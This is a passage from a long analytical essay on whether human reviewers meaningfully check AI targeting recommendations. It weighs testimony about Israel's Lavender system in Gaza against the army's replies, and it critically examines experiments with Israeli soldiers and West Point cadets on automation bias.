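Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war the new system produced 100 a day. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that these figures count proposed targets, and that strikes did not rise in the same proportion. One soldier from the targeting unit told +972 that staff worked quickly from a checklist, had no time to examine targets in depth, and felt their superiors judged them by how many they produced.

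Abraham explained in an interview with Democracy Now! that the third system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people named on Lavender's list and signalled when they were at home. This signal supplied a time to strike. All three were decision-support systems.

### The officers' testimony and the army's reply

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI to find people to kill. They said that in the first weeks the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine why the system had chosen a person or to look at the raw intelligence.

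One of the six said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the person was male. An officer quoted by GreatReporter said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to Abraham, the officers worked this way even though the army knew that Lavender made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militants, or none.

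The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of his own routine. Other officers also described checks lasting seconds, but later accounts have applied his figure more broadly than he did. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını*, an openly hostile article by a Turkish broadcaster, presents it as the army's average, though nobody has published the data needed to calculate one.

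The only public sources for the 37,000 names and the 10% error rate are likewise unnamed officers, and Meyer noted in Fortune that the magazine could not verify their accounts. The army has confirmed less. It has publicly described both Lavender and the Gospel as tools that help analysts, and in November 2023 it said that the Gospel produced targets "at a fast pace".

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) answered the Lavender allegations in a statement to the Guardian. The IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of people confirmed as eligible for attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It also said its directives required analysts to verify independently that each target met the legal definition.

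The army's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a system that scores people for likely membership. But a database could hold such scores, and the army may mean only that the software makes no final identification. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but it cautions that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the systems.

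### Does the 20-second claim hold up?

Elliott observes that the army never explicitly denied the 20-second checks. The army described what its rules required, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks, so the two accounts could both be accurate. This is the simplest reading, though the army has not confirmed the 20-second figure either.

The army's more substantial objection is that these officers saw only the beginning of the process. An unnamed Israeli military source described five stages in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*. Analysts compile the intelligence, and an officer who is not an analyst verifies it. Planners who took no part in the intelligence work then prepare the strike, lawyers review both the intelligence and the plan, and a commander approves the strike, rejects it or sends it back. New information can still stop the strike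 after that. This testimony is also anonymous, and the source was responding to *NAZA* in 2026, so his description may not match what officers did in October 2023.

If his account is right, the 20-second check was one of several. But as in Belgrade, the later checks would catch a wrong name only if somebody obtained independent information about the man.

An air force reservist describes stricter checks in The Times of Israel Blogs' *The airstrikes we canceled*. The reservist says targets such as commanders and weapons depots needed corroboration from two independent sources, and many strikes were cancelled during the approval process. Such corroboration is the kind of information a reviewer of Lavender's output needed. But part of the reservist's job was requesting strikes for troops on the ground, which differs from bombing junior militants at home, and the reservist doesn't say how many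 strikes were cancelled.

Outsiders have tried to assess the competing claims using the pace of the bombing. Elliott cites the air force's announcement that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Even assuming that ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time, which he calls a generous guess, he finds it implausible that they reviewed the strikes diligently.

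His own figures allow each lawyer nearly 17 minutes per target. +972 reports another army count of 2,687 targets in the first five days, which would allow nearly 27 minutes. Both are short times for deciding whether to bomb a house, but far longer than 20 seconds. The pace of the strikes is therefore consistent with either account, especially since some of the targets were probably rocket sites the army had already vetted before the war.

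A former military lawyer named Cox disputed Elliott's argument in the comments below it. He pointed out that armies do not require a lawyer to read every target file, and he warned against trusting anonymous sources. He also said he had conducted thousands of such reviews, and that several times his concerns had averted a strike that would undoubtedly have caused civilian casualties. His account is unverified and comes at least partly from Afghanistan, where the tempo was much lower. Still, it is a rare first-hand claim that review stopped specific mistakes, made by someone who had time to read the files.

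Other testimony supports the officers. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence source who told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all". *NAZA*'s makers say that some of their 24 witnesses took part in final authorisations. That would answer the objection that the witnesses saw only the early stages.

Some of the film's witnesses, however, may be the same officers who spoke in 2024. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Documentary alleging Israel committed wanton killing in Gaza gets standing ovation* (2026) reports that the directors interviewed the witnesses over three years and published some of their accounts in +972 and the Guardian before finishing the film. Academic work such as Downey's, which calls the human safeguard a "convenient fallacy", also draws on Abraham's articles, so it interprets the testimony but doesn't confirm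 it.

On balance, the claim that some officers approved names in seconds during the first weeks is credible. Several people described it, and the army's replies mostly concern its rules. The evidence does not establish how common the practice was or how long it lasted. It also does not compare strikes that followed short checks with strikes that followed long ones, so it describes the quality of the review but not its effect. Researchers have since tested a replica of such a system on Israeli personnel, which comes closer to measuring that effect.

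### How much work would a proper check have taken?

Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one analyst. At 30 minutes each, it would take 18,500 hours.

The half-hour checks would have taken 66 analysts five weeks, working eight hours a day. Kochavi said the army's targeting unit had hundreds of officers and soldiers. Many had other duties, and not all would have been qualified to judge whether a man belonged to Hamas. Even so, an army that had called up reservists for a major war could have managed the checks, particularly if it had been willing to strike fewer homes in the first month.

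Suppose that 3,700 of the names were wrong and a half-hour check caught 60% of them, the rate of the careful reviewer in the earlier example. The check would have removed 2,220 people from the list and required a little over eight hours of work for each one. The 60% is invented, and reaching it would depend on analysts finding independent information within the half hour.

Confirming that the target is male catches one type of mistake, such as a phone that now belongs to a woman in the family, but it cannot distinguish a fighter from his brother. GreatReporter cites a Human Rights Watch analysis of Israeli military publications, which described methods that treated shared chat groups and repeated changes of phone or address as signs of militancy. Displaced families often change address and borrow phones. To avoid mistaking them for militants, an analyst would have to find out who was using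 the phone and why that person had moved, which takes longer than 20 seconds.

### What the 10% covers

The system may have wrongly marked 3,700 people, or 10 percent of the 37,000 on its list. The number who died because of these errors is unknown. The army did not strike everyone on the list, and the 15,000 targets it hit in the first 35 days also included tunnels, rocket launchers and high-rise buildings.

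The reports don't define "error". It could cover only people with no connection to an armed group, or also those with a loose one, such as a man who worked for the Hamas-run government but never fought. The same list would have a higher error rate under the broader definition. GreatReporter notes that the figure came from sources describing an internal assessment and that nobody has independently audited it.

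The error rate would also change with the threshold. If the army measured 10% on a list of people with very high scores and then lowered the threshold to add names, the longer list would probably contain a larger share of mistakes. Abraham's sources do not make clear whether the assessment covered the 37,000 or an earlier, narrower list.

+972 reports that Israel estimated Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000. If 90% of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list were right, the list contained 33,300 real militants. Lavender would have had to find nearly every Hamas member and several thousand members of Islamic Jihad, which would be remarkable for a system that infers membership from phone records. More likely, one of the numbers is wrong. The estimate of Hamas's size may have been too low, the assessors may have used a broad definition of a militant, or the real error rate may have been well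 above 10%.

Later records may not settle this. TRT Haber cites a +972 investigation which found that when the army killed people the algorithm had marked, it recorded them all as terrorists. If so, using those records to measure Lavender's accuracy would make it look nearly always right.

### What policy had fixed before the reviewer looked

A reviewer who confirmed that a man was in Hamas had answered only one question about the strike. Abraham's sources say their superiors had already largely decided how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill, whether to bomb the man at home, and which bomb to use.

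Before a strike, intelligence staff estimated how many civilians it would kill and put the number in the target's file. One of +972's sources said that when the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target whose file listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. A security official who took part in earlier operations said that, in those operations, a strike on a house with five expected civilian deaths was approved only if a senior Hamas commander was living there.

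Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks after 7 October, the rules permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. One witness in *NAZA* calls 20 the "benchmark". GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) describes a separate investigation that supports this claim. The investigation used dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It traced the change in the rules to an order issued at 1pm on 7 October, which let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks that risked killing up to 20 civilians, including attacks on low-ranking fighters.

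In a ten-page response in October 2026, the army denied that its directives had ever automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk (Fabian, *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*). It acknowledged numerical thresholds, but said that they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to weigh the expected deaths against the military advantage.

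These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An order that lets mid-ranking officers accept up to 20 deaths sets the rank of the approver, as the army says, but it also removes the need for a more senior officer to agree. The army has not published how often mid-ranking officers refused strikes below that number, which would show whether they treated 20 as a limit or as permission to approve any strike below it.

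The film's most serious claim has weaker support. One participant said that commanders had approved risking 500 civilian deaths to kill a single target. Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reports the army's answer that there is no evidence for this and that nobody can independently verify the speaker's service or role. The Israeli journalist Raviv Drucker, who has seen the film, doubted that its makers could have verified such allegations, because he had failed to confirm soldiers' stories himself. In The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), Abraham replies that the film-makers had verified the witnesses' identities and the cases they discussed, and that Guardian editors had access to the raw material. The argument about what review could change does not depend on the 500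 figure, since the lower limits have better evidence and already allow far more bystanders than targets to be killed.

The officers said the army usually attacked marked men at home at night, with their families present, because they were easiest to find there. They also said that crews often used unguided bombs on junior militants because the army did not want to waste expensive bombs on them. The army responds that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that aircraft systems calculate the release point to make them precise, and that most of its munitions were guided. It also says staff chose the munition for each target with nearby civilians in mind. But accuracy does not protect a family when the bomb is aimed at their home.

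### How many deaths could a better check have prevented?

In a hypothetical set of 100 strikes on homes, each bomb kills the marked man and five civilian relatives who live with him. Ten of the marked men are also civilians, in line with the reported error rate. The strikes kill 510 civilians, made up of 500 relatives and the ten wrongly marked men. The table shows how this total changes under different reviews and under a different policy, assuming for simplicity that reviewers never reject a correct target.

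| Change | Strikes | Civilians killed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check of identity | 100 | 510 | – |
| Reviewer catches 60% of wrong names | 94 | 474 | 7% |
| Reviewer catches every wrong name | 90 | 450 | 12% |
| No check, but two bystanders die per strike instead of five | 100 | 210 | 59% |

The numbers are hypothetical, but the pattern holds generally. If k bystanders die in each strike and a share e of the marked men are civilians, then a perfect identity check prevents this share of the civilian deaths:

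e(k + 1) / (k + e)

If no bystanders die (k = 0), the check prevents every civilian death. At an error rate of 10% and with 20 bystanders killed per strike, it prevents about 10% of civilian deaths. The more bystander deaths the rules allow, the smaller the share of civilian deaths a reviewer can prevent by correctly identifying the target.

Ten percent is still many people. Around 15,000 Palestinians had reportedly died by late November 2023. A tenth of that would be 1,500 lives, though not all 15,000 died in strikes on marked men. The share would be larger if Lavender was wrong more often than its users believed. With an error rate of 30% and five bystanders killed per strike, a perfect check would prevent about a third of the civilian deaths.

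The Times of Israel puts the death toll for the whole war at more than 73,000 Palestinians and reports Israeli officials' estimate that two or three civilians died for every militant. That ratio doesn't distinguish bystanders from people the army mistook for militants, so we can't tell from it how many deaths a better identity check would have prevented.

Many of the early strikes did not depend on identifying a person, so reviewing Lavender's names would not have affected them. The army classed 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days as "power targets". According to +972's sources, these were high-rises and public buildings that the army attacked largely to put pressure on civilians. The army says that all these attacks had a legitimate military target.

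Other checks could have saved people even when the target was correctly identified. On 10 October 2023, an air strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people, most of them women and children. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was out at the time. A soldier in *NAZA* describes a strike on an apartment that killed a man's two young daughters after he had gone out and left his phone behind. IMEMC, a Palestinian news site, summarises testimony that this happened on several occasions because officers did not verify the target's location in real time. Somebody watching the door might have prevented these deaths, but rechecking the man's score or his phone's location would not have.

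The estimate of civilian deaths also needed checking. One of +972's sources claimed in 2023 that the army knew "exactly" how many civilians each home strike would kill, but the officers who spoke in 2024 said automated counts of the people in a house were often wrong. Human Rights Watch (2024) explains that this could happen because the army used phone-mast data to estimate how many civilians remained in an area, while power cuts and damaged networks were putting phones out of service. A street full of people could therefore look nearly empty. The reservist says the army also used aerial images and other data, and that the result was neither exact nor a guess. If the count was too low, an officer could stay within the limit on paper and still kill many more people than it allowed.

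More time would have helped here. Another of +972's sources said the army sometimes bombed a wide area around a phone signal, killing civilians, to avoid the extra work of finding the target more precisely.

How much more a reviewer could have prevented depends on which side is right about the limits. If the limit of 20 deaths was permission given in advance, the officer approving a junior militant's name had little to decide beyond who the man was. If the army is right that every commander weighed the expected deaths afresh, commanders could have refused any of these strikes because of the families inside. In that case, most bystanders died because commanders judged the expected number of deaths in the file acceptable, not because someone failed to notice something.

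## Experiments with Israeli soldiers and West Point cadets

The officer in Gaza who spent about 20 seconds on each name could not know whether he would have spent longer if a human analyst had supplied the same name. Researchers can test this by showing soldiers proposed strikes and varying whether the intelligence comes from a person or a machine. They can also give people deliberately wrong advice and count how many accept it. Two studies from 2026 used these methods, one with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and the other with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

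Both studies found less deference to machines than critics of military AI tend to assume, but neither compares strikes with human review to strikes without it. The Israeli study compares soldiers' willingness to approve a strike when the intelligence comes from a machine and when it comes from a person. The West Point study compares people's answers before and after they receive advice, and compares cadets with civilians.

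### A replica of a real targeting system

Yahli Shereshevsky, who teaches law at the University of Haifa, ran the Israeli study with the political scientist Michael Gross and with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. The project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes how decision-makers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human assessments because they worry about AI's limits and who answers for its errors.

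The researchers replicated the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting, according to the abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reprinted on his blog (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*). They then ran two experiments on how the replica affected combat decisions.

Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, according to the summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026). The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause high collateral damage, but giving participants more detailed information eliminated it. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

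The extra caution about civilian harm matters because checking a man's identity does little to protect his relatives when a bomb hits his home, as in Gaza. A reviewer who hesitates because of the relatives could prevent many more deaths than one who only checks identity. If Israeli officers in the war had reacted as these participants did, their distrust of the machine would have held back some of the strikes most dangerous to bystanders.

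That effect may not persist through a long chain of approvals. The Israeli military source told JNS that analysts compile the intelligence before a commander sees it. By then, a name that came from software may look like an analyst's finding, so even a commander who distrusts machine recommendations may not recognize it as one.

The study also measures the difference between two approval rates, but the rubber-stamp claim, that reviewers approve whatever the machine proposes, depends more on the rates themselves. Suppose that 95% of participants approve a strike proposed by an officer and 85% approve the same strike proposed by software. That gap would show algorithm aversion, but participants would still approve most of the software's targets. If the rates were 50% and 40%, the gap would be the same ten points, but participants would reject most of the software's targets. Shereshevsky's summary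 and the abstract report the direction of the gap but not the approval rates, so they are consistent with either case.

For the same reason, finding no automation bias in this comparison does not mean that participants trusted the machine the right amount. They may have trusted both sources too much and the human one slightly more. Reviewers completely trusted the work of the human intelligence officer who put the Yugoslav headquarters at the wrong location in Belgrade.

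### Did explanation help them judge?

According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features, which show users part of the basis for a recommendation, reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. More thoughtful evaluation would be a clear benefit, but reduced aversion helps only if the recommendations are good, since the same explanation could also make a reviewer comfortable with a bad one.

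A commenter on Schneier's post, citing specific pages and tables in the paper, says that both experiments compared AI with human analysts and that the scenarios in the second included three points of source data. A blog comment is weak evidence, but if this one is accurate, the explained and unexplained recommendations came from separate experiments, and differences between the two groups of participants might account for some of the change.

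Three points of source data could help a reviewer a great deal or hardly at all. In the Airwars story, Christo's analyst could see the evidence behind his score. Showing this evidence makes the score easier to believe. It could also let an alert analyst notice that the evidence was weak, but it would not provide independent information.

The same commenter says that approval was higher among people who wanted revenge on the enemy, among men, and among conservatives. If so, the choice of reviewer affects what gets approved, regardless of the software. An army that calls up reviewers in the weeks after a massacre may get more approvals for the same recommendations than it would in peacetime.

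### Nine thousand civilians and a coin toss

The West Point study reuses an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) first described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, several of its allies, China and Russia. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

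Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and immediate feedback. They then saw ten test pictures in which the aircraft was partly covered, and had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each one. In the five easier rounds, they could still see enough of the aircraft to identify it. In some of the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

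After each answer, a "team member" gave a recommendation, and the participant could keep the original answer or change it. The survey described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing and training. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer was final.

The survey randomized whether the advice was right. With two possible answers to each question, the advice was therefore no better than a coin toss, however well tested the adviser was supposed to be. Participants did not know this. Random advice contradicts a person's first answer in about half of all rounds, so someone who always followed it would change about 50% of their answers. Participants changed 23%, which means they accepted a little under half of the advice that contradicted them.

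They also had good reason to take advice. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice pictures right, or 53%, when guessing would produce 50%. Those who did better in practice changed their answers less often.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index and estimated how often people at each level would change an answer on an AI's advice. The estimate rose from 20% for people with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

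The curve is plausible, but its upper end is based on few people. Only 25 of some 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly. The curve also counts every changed answer, including those where good advice corrected a mistake, so a high point shows more reliance on the AI but not necessarily more errors.

Whether participants favored human or AI advice depended on how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers most often for a human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when it was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may consider even an unfinished algorithm safer than an untrained analyst.

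### What the cadets did

In May 2025, researchers ran the same experiment with cadets taking West Point's compulsory international relations course. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results. Lauren Kahn also co-wrote the CSET study of Aegis and Patriot. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey, for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

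The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the civilians. They also changed their answers less often after receiving advice, though the paper's figures for this are inconsistent. Its discussion reports 6.5% for the cadets and 11.6% for the civilians, while its summary tables report 14% and 23%. Even by the higher figures, the cadets accepted little more than a quarter of the advice that contradicted their answers.

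The cadets changed 6.5% of their answers when the adviser was an AI and 6.1% when it was a person, a difference that was not statistically significant. The description of the adviser's training had a larger effect. They changed 8.5% of answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, since an officer should rely more on a system that has passed its tests.

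Listening more to a well-tested adviser is sensible outside the laboratory. In the experiment, however, the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other, so cadets gained nothing by listening to it more. This suggests that reviewers may defer more to a system if a manufacturer or senior officer tells them it has been extensively tested, even if the tests were poor.

### How often did they accept wrong advice?

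To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI. They counted participants as following wrong advice if they switched from the right answer to the AI's wrong one, and as rejecting right advice if the AI was correct and they did not switch.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
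| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages understate how often people gave in to wrong advice, because they seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and an AI advised them in about 44% of those, or 519, which is almost exactly the 516 in the table. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 1,580, close to the reported 1,592.

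If the advice was wrong in half of these rounds, as the random assignment implies, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 rounds (7.8%) and civilians in 143 of about 796 (18%). The adjusted probabilities in the bottom row, 8.3% and 18.2%, are very close to these rates. They are the better figures to quote because they come from a statistical model that uses only rounds with wrong advice and allows for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets' rate is a little under half the civilians' rate.

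The figures for rejecting right advice have a more serious problem, which is that in most of the cadets' 229 "rejections" they had very likely already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. If about 258 of their rounds had right advice, 229 would be 89% of them. For the advice to have contradicted the cadets in all 229, they would need to have got at least 89% of these pictures wrong at first glance, after getting 77% right in practice.

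Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. It also seems to count people who agreed with the AI, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that participants were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. Nor does it show that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms, even though the two percentages are nearly identical.

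### Deference and poor eyesight

The 8.3% chance of following wrong advice leaves out cases where the cadet and the AI misidentified the aircraft in the same way. The cadet then had no reason to switch, and the wrong answer stood. The study does not count this as automation bias, but in a real review the mistake would get through, so the 8.3% figure does not imply that reviewers would catch 91.7% of the AI's mistakes.

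The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how many errors would come from misreading the aircraft and how many from trusting the AI. Suppose cadets first got 77% of the easier test pictures right, as they did in practice. If the AI's advice were always wrong, they would switch away from about 8 of their 77 right answers in every 100, leaving 69. Of the 31 wrong answers, 23 would come from misreading and 8 from trust. The same calculation for the civilians gives 34 right answers and 66 wrong ones, 48 from misreading and 18 from trust.

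The real numbers were probably worse, because the test pictures had a time limit and the practice ones did not. Still, on this estimate, most of the errors the cadets missed had little to do with deference to the AI. Training the same reviewers to recognise aircraft better might stop more mistakes than only teaching them to be sceptical of AI.

### Does West Point deserve the credit?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI tools, and the cadets' answers to the survey's general questions are consistent with informed caution. They were more likely than the civilians to see AI as exciting and useful and less likely to call it sinister, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. The share of civilians who believed AI was more accurate than humans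 was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

Other differences could have produced the same result. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more common. Kahn and colleagues accept that this probably raised the cadets' familiarity with AI, but argue that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding had changed little. The first argument is stronger than the second, because the experiment also measures how people respond to something called an AI.

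The cadets and civilians also differed in ways other than training. The cadets were American volunteers from a selective academy, and 72% were male. The civilians were young survey panel members from nine countries, and 43% were male. The statistical model adjusts for some of these differences, but it cannot separate the effect of West Point's training from the effect of whom it admits. To do that, researchers would need to test cadets when they arrive and again after the training, or train half of a group and compare it with the rest.

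### Why approving less is not judging better

In the Israeli study, "algorithm aversion" means trusting a machine less than a person, while in the West Point study it means failing to take a machine's correct advice. A reviewer could show the first kind and still make excellent decisions if the machine was less reliable than the analysts.

Reviewers who distrust the software might refuse a fifth of its recommendations without being able to tell which are wrong. In the earlier example, with 1,000 recommendations of which 100 are wrong, they would stop 20 wrong ones and 180 right ones. Of the 800 strikes that followed, 80 would be wrong, the same 10% as with no review. The careful reviewer from that example refused 105 recommendations and stopped 60 of the wrong ones.

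The careful reviewer is much better by the usual measures, but this changes if the strikes also kill bystanders. The last column below assumes that each strike kills five civilian bystanders, as in the Gaza example, and adds the people wrongly marked as militants.

| Reviewer | Refused | Wrong strikes that remain | Share of strikes wrong | Civilian deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrustful, cannot tell good from bad | 200 | 80 | 10% | 1,020 |
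| Careful | 105 | 40 | 4.5% | 585 |

The distrustful reviewer judges worse than the careful reviewer but saves more civilians, because every refused strike spares the people next to the target. However, the distrustful reviewer also refuses strikes on 180 real targets, compared with 45 for the careful one. A commander and a resident of the target area could reasonably disagree about which reviewer they would prefer.

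The Israeli result could therefore benefit civilians even if the participants showed no skill at spotting wrong targets, but a higher refusal rate is not evidence of that skill. To measure it, researchers have to include recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many the soldiers reject. The West Point study did this with pictures of aircraft, a much easier task than deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group.

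### Other evidence on soldiers' trust

An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes tests in which AI-generated inputs had no detectable effect on people's decisions. The participants seemed confident in what they could see for themselves. According to the article, such tools may still have an effect in the field, and research is needed into when people trust a machine's data.

This fits with the West Point results. Each cadet looked at a picture and decided what it showed before receiving the AI's input, and most kept their first answer. People with direct evidence of their own seem fairly hard to mislead. By contrast, the reviewer of a targeting system usually sees the name the software has recommended before forming any view of the person.

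An army could copy the experiment's order by having an analyst study the evidence about a man and write down a judgment before seeing the system's score for him. The evidence would still come from the same phones and cameras, so a mistake in the data would distort both the analyst's judgment and the system's score. This procedure would also take longer than checking a finished recommendation, and it would be pointless if the analyst had only a few seconds.

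Surveys also suggest caution among military personnel. Brookings reports experimental evidence that US troops' willingness to work alongside AI depends on a tight balance of technical, operational and oversight considerations. It also cites a 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, which found that soldiers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when ground forces were under fire. Drone operators disputed that finding. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military participants trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how to use and supervise it.

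Such surveys record what people think they would accept. The officers in Abraham's reports may well have given equally cautious answers in peacetime. The aircraft test is better evidence than a survey because people had to act on the advice, though nothing happened if they were wrong.

### What neither experiment tests

Each cadet judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes. At 20 seconds per name, a wartime analyst could review more than 1,400 names in an eight-hour shift. Neither experiment shows how the same person would behave near the end of such a shift or after a week of them.

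Long use may also build more trust in a system than ten pictures can. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The cadets' adviser was wrong half the time. A targeting system that is right nine times out of ten would give its reviewers long runs of good recommendations, and they might stop checking before the next bad one.

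The short time limit in the West Point study is less of a problem than it seems. Cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft, less than the officer in Gaza spent on each name. They could still reject most of the wrong advice because, in the easier rounds, the picture contained everything they needed. Comparing the shape of a wing with a guide can take only a few seconds, but finding out who has been using a phone takes longer.

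Nobody gave the cadets orders about the advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could tell personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants. The error would then lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedure, and the person who followed it might have no automation bias. Abraham's sources described something similar when they said the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing such effects in experiments with whole teams, and repeating the study with sergeants and mid-career officers.

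Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the study also could not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem when a machine raises no alert. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so in the rounds without advice their first answer was final. Reviewers made this kind of error before the Belgrade embassy bombing, when the no-strike list did not contain the embassy's new address.

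Participants also had nothing to fear from a wrong answer. A real reviewer may worry about being blamed when a mistake kills civilians. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with the US public, partly on how much people blame a drone operator for such mistakes. A reviewer may also worry about a superior's anger when a militant escapes. The first worry favors rejecting a strike and the second favors approving it, so it is hard to guess how adding them would change the results.

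People may behave better when they know that someone is studying them. One of Schneier's readers raised this concern about the Israeli participants and noted that their caution fits poorly with reports of 20-second approvals. The concern is fair, but it affects the comparison between human and machine sources less, because both sets of answers came from people who knew they were in a study.

### What is left of the rubber-stamp claim

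*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes a strong version of the rubber-stamp claim. It argues that oversight "on the loop", in which a person supervises a system and can step in, collapses under realistic conditions because of automation bias, shorter decision times and the mismatch between the speed of machines and of human thought. RUSI cites similar factors in the hurried checks reported in Gaza: automation bias, pressure to produce and approve large numbers of targets, and tired analysts.

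The experiments bear on only one item in these lists. The Israeli results are evidence against the idea that soldiers trust a recommendation more because a machine produced it; if anything, the participants trusted it less. The West Point results show that cadets can resist wrong advice from an AI when they can check it, though they still followed it in roughly one case in twelve. Together, the results make it harder to claim that automation bias affects every reviewer. Shereshevsky is right that legal and ethical scholars often assume this bias without evidence.

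But a reviewer can approve everything a machine proposes without trusting it. An analyst who doubts the software may still approve 400 names in a day because a superior wants 400, or because refusing one means an hour of paperwork. To an observer, this would look the same as automation bias, but it would need a different remedy, because training the analyst to be sceptical would change nothing while the superior still wanted 400 names.

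The experiments also cannot show what happened in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues say in a footnote that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. They base this on a Washington Post article from December 2024, not on their own data. Commanders can accept a low level of confidence while their officers also check quickly, so the two accounts could both be true. The testimony that some officers checked this quickly in the first weeks remains credible, and the experiments give a reason to look for the cause of the quick checks in orders and workload as well as psychology.

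Shereshevsky considers the number of targets a more profound risk than anything he tested. In an article with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University, he argues that the law of war permits armies to attack lawful targets but doesn't oblige them to. Armies have always left many such targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they lacked the capacity to find and strike them all. Software removes much of that limit on capacity. He notes that this argument is theoretical, and that nobody yet knows whether armies without such systems would have caused much less destruction in wars like the one in Gaza.

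He compares a hypothetical human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If reviewers distrusted the system enough to reject half of its recommendations, they would still approve 9,125, about 91 times as many as the human process would find.

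## Where reviewers' errors can be counted: Air Force planning trials and mammograms

After most air strikes, nobody establishes whether the target was the right one, so nobody can tell whether the person who approved it made a mistake. Mistakes are easier to identify in simulated battles, where judges can check every plan, and in breast-cancer screening, where biopsies and later scans show who had cancer. Since 2025, the US Air Force has run trials in which AI tools propose attack plans to its staff. Radiologists have run experiments in which some of the AI's suggestions are deliberately wrong.

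### The Air Force's planning trials

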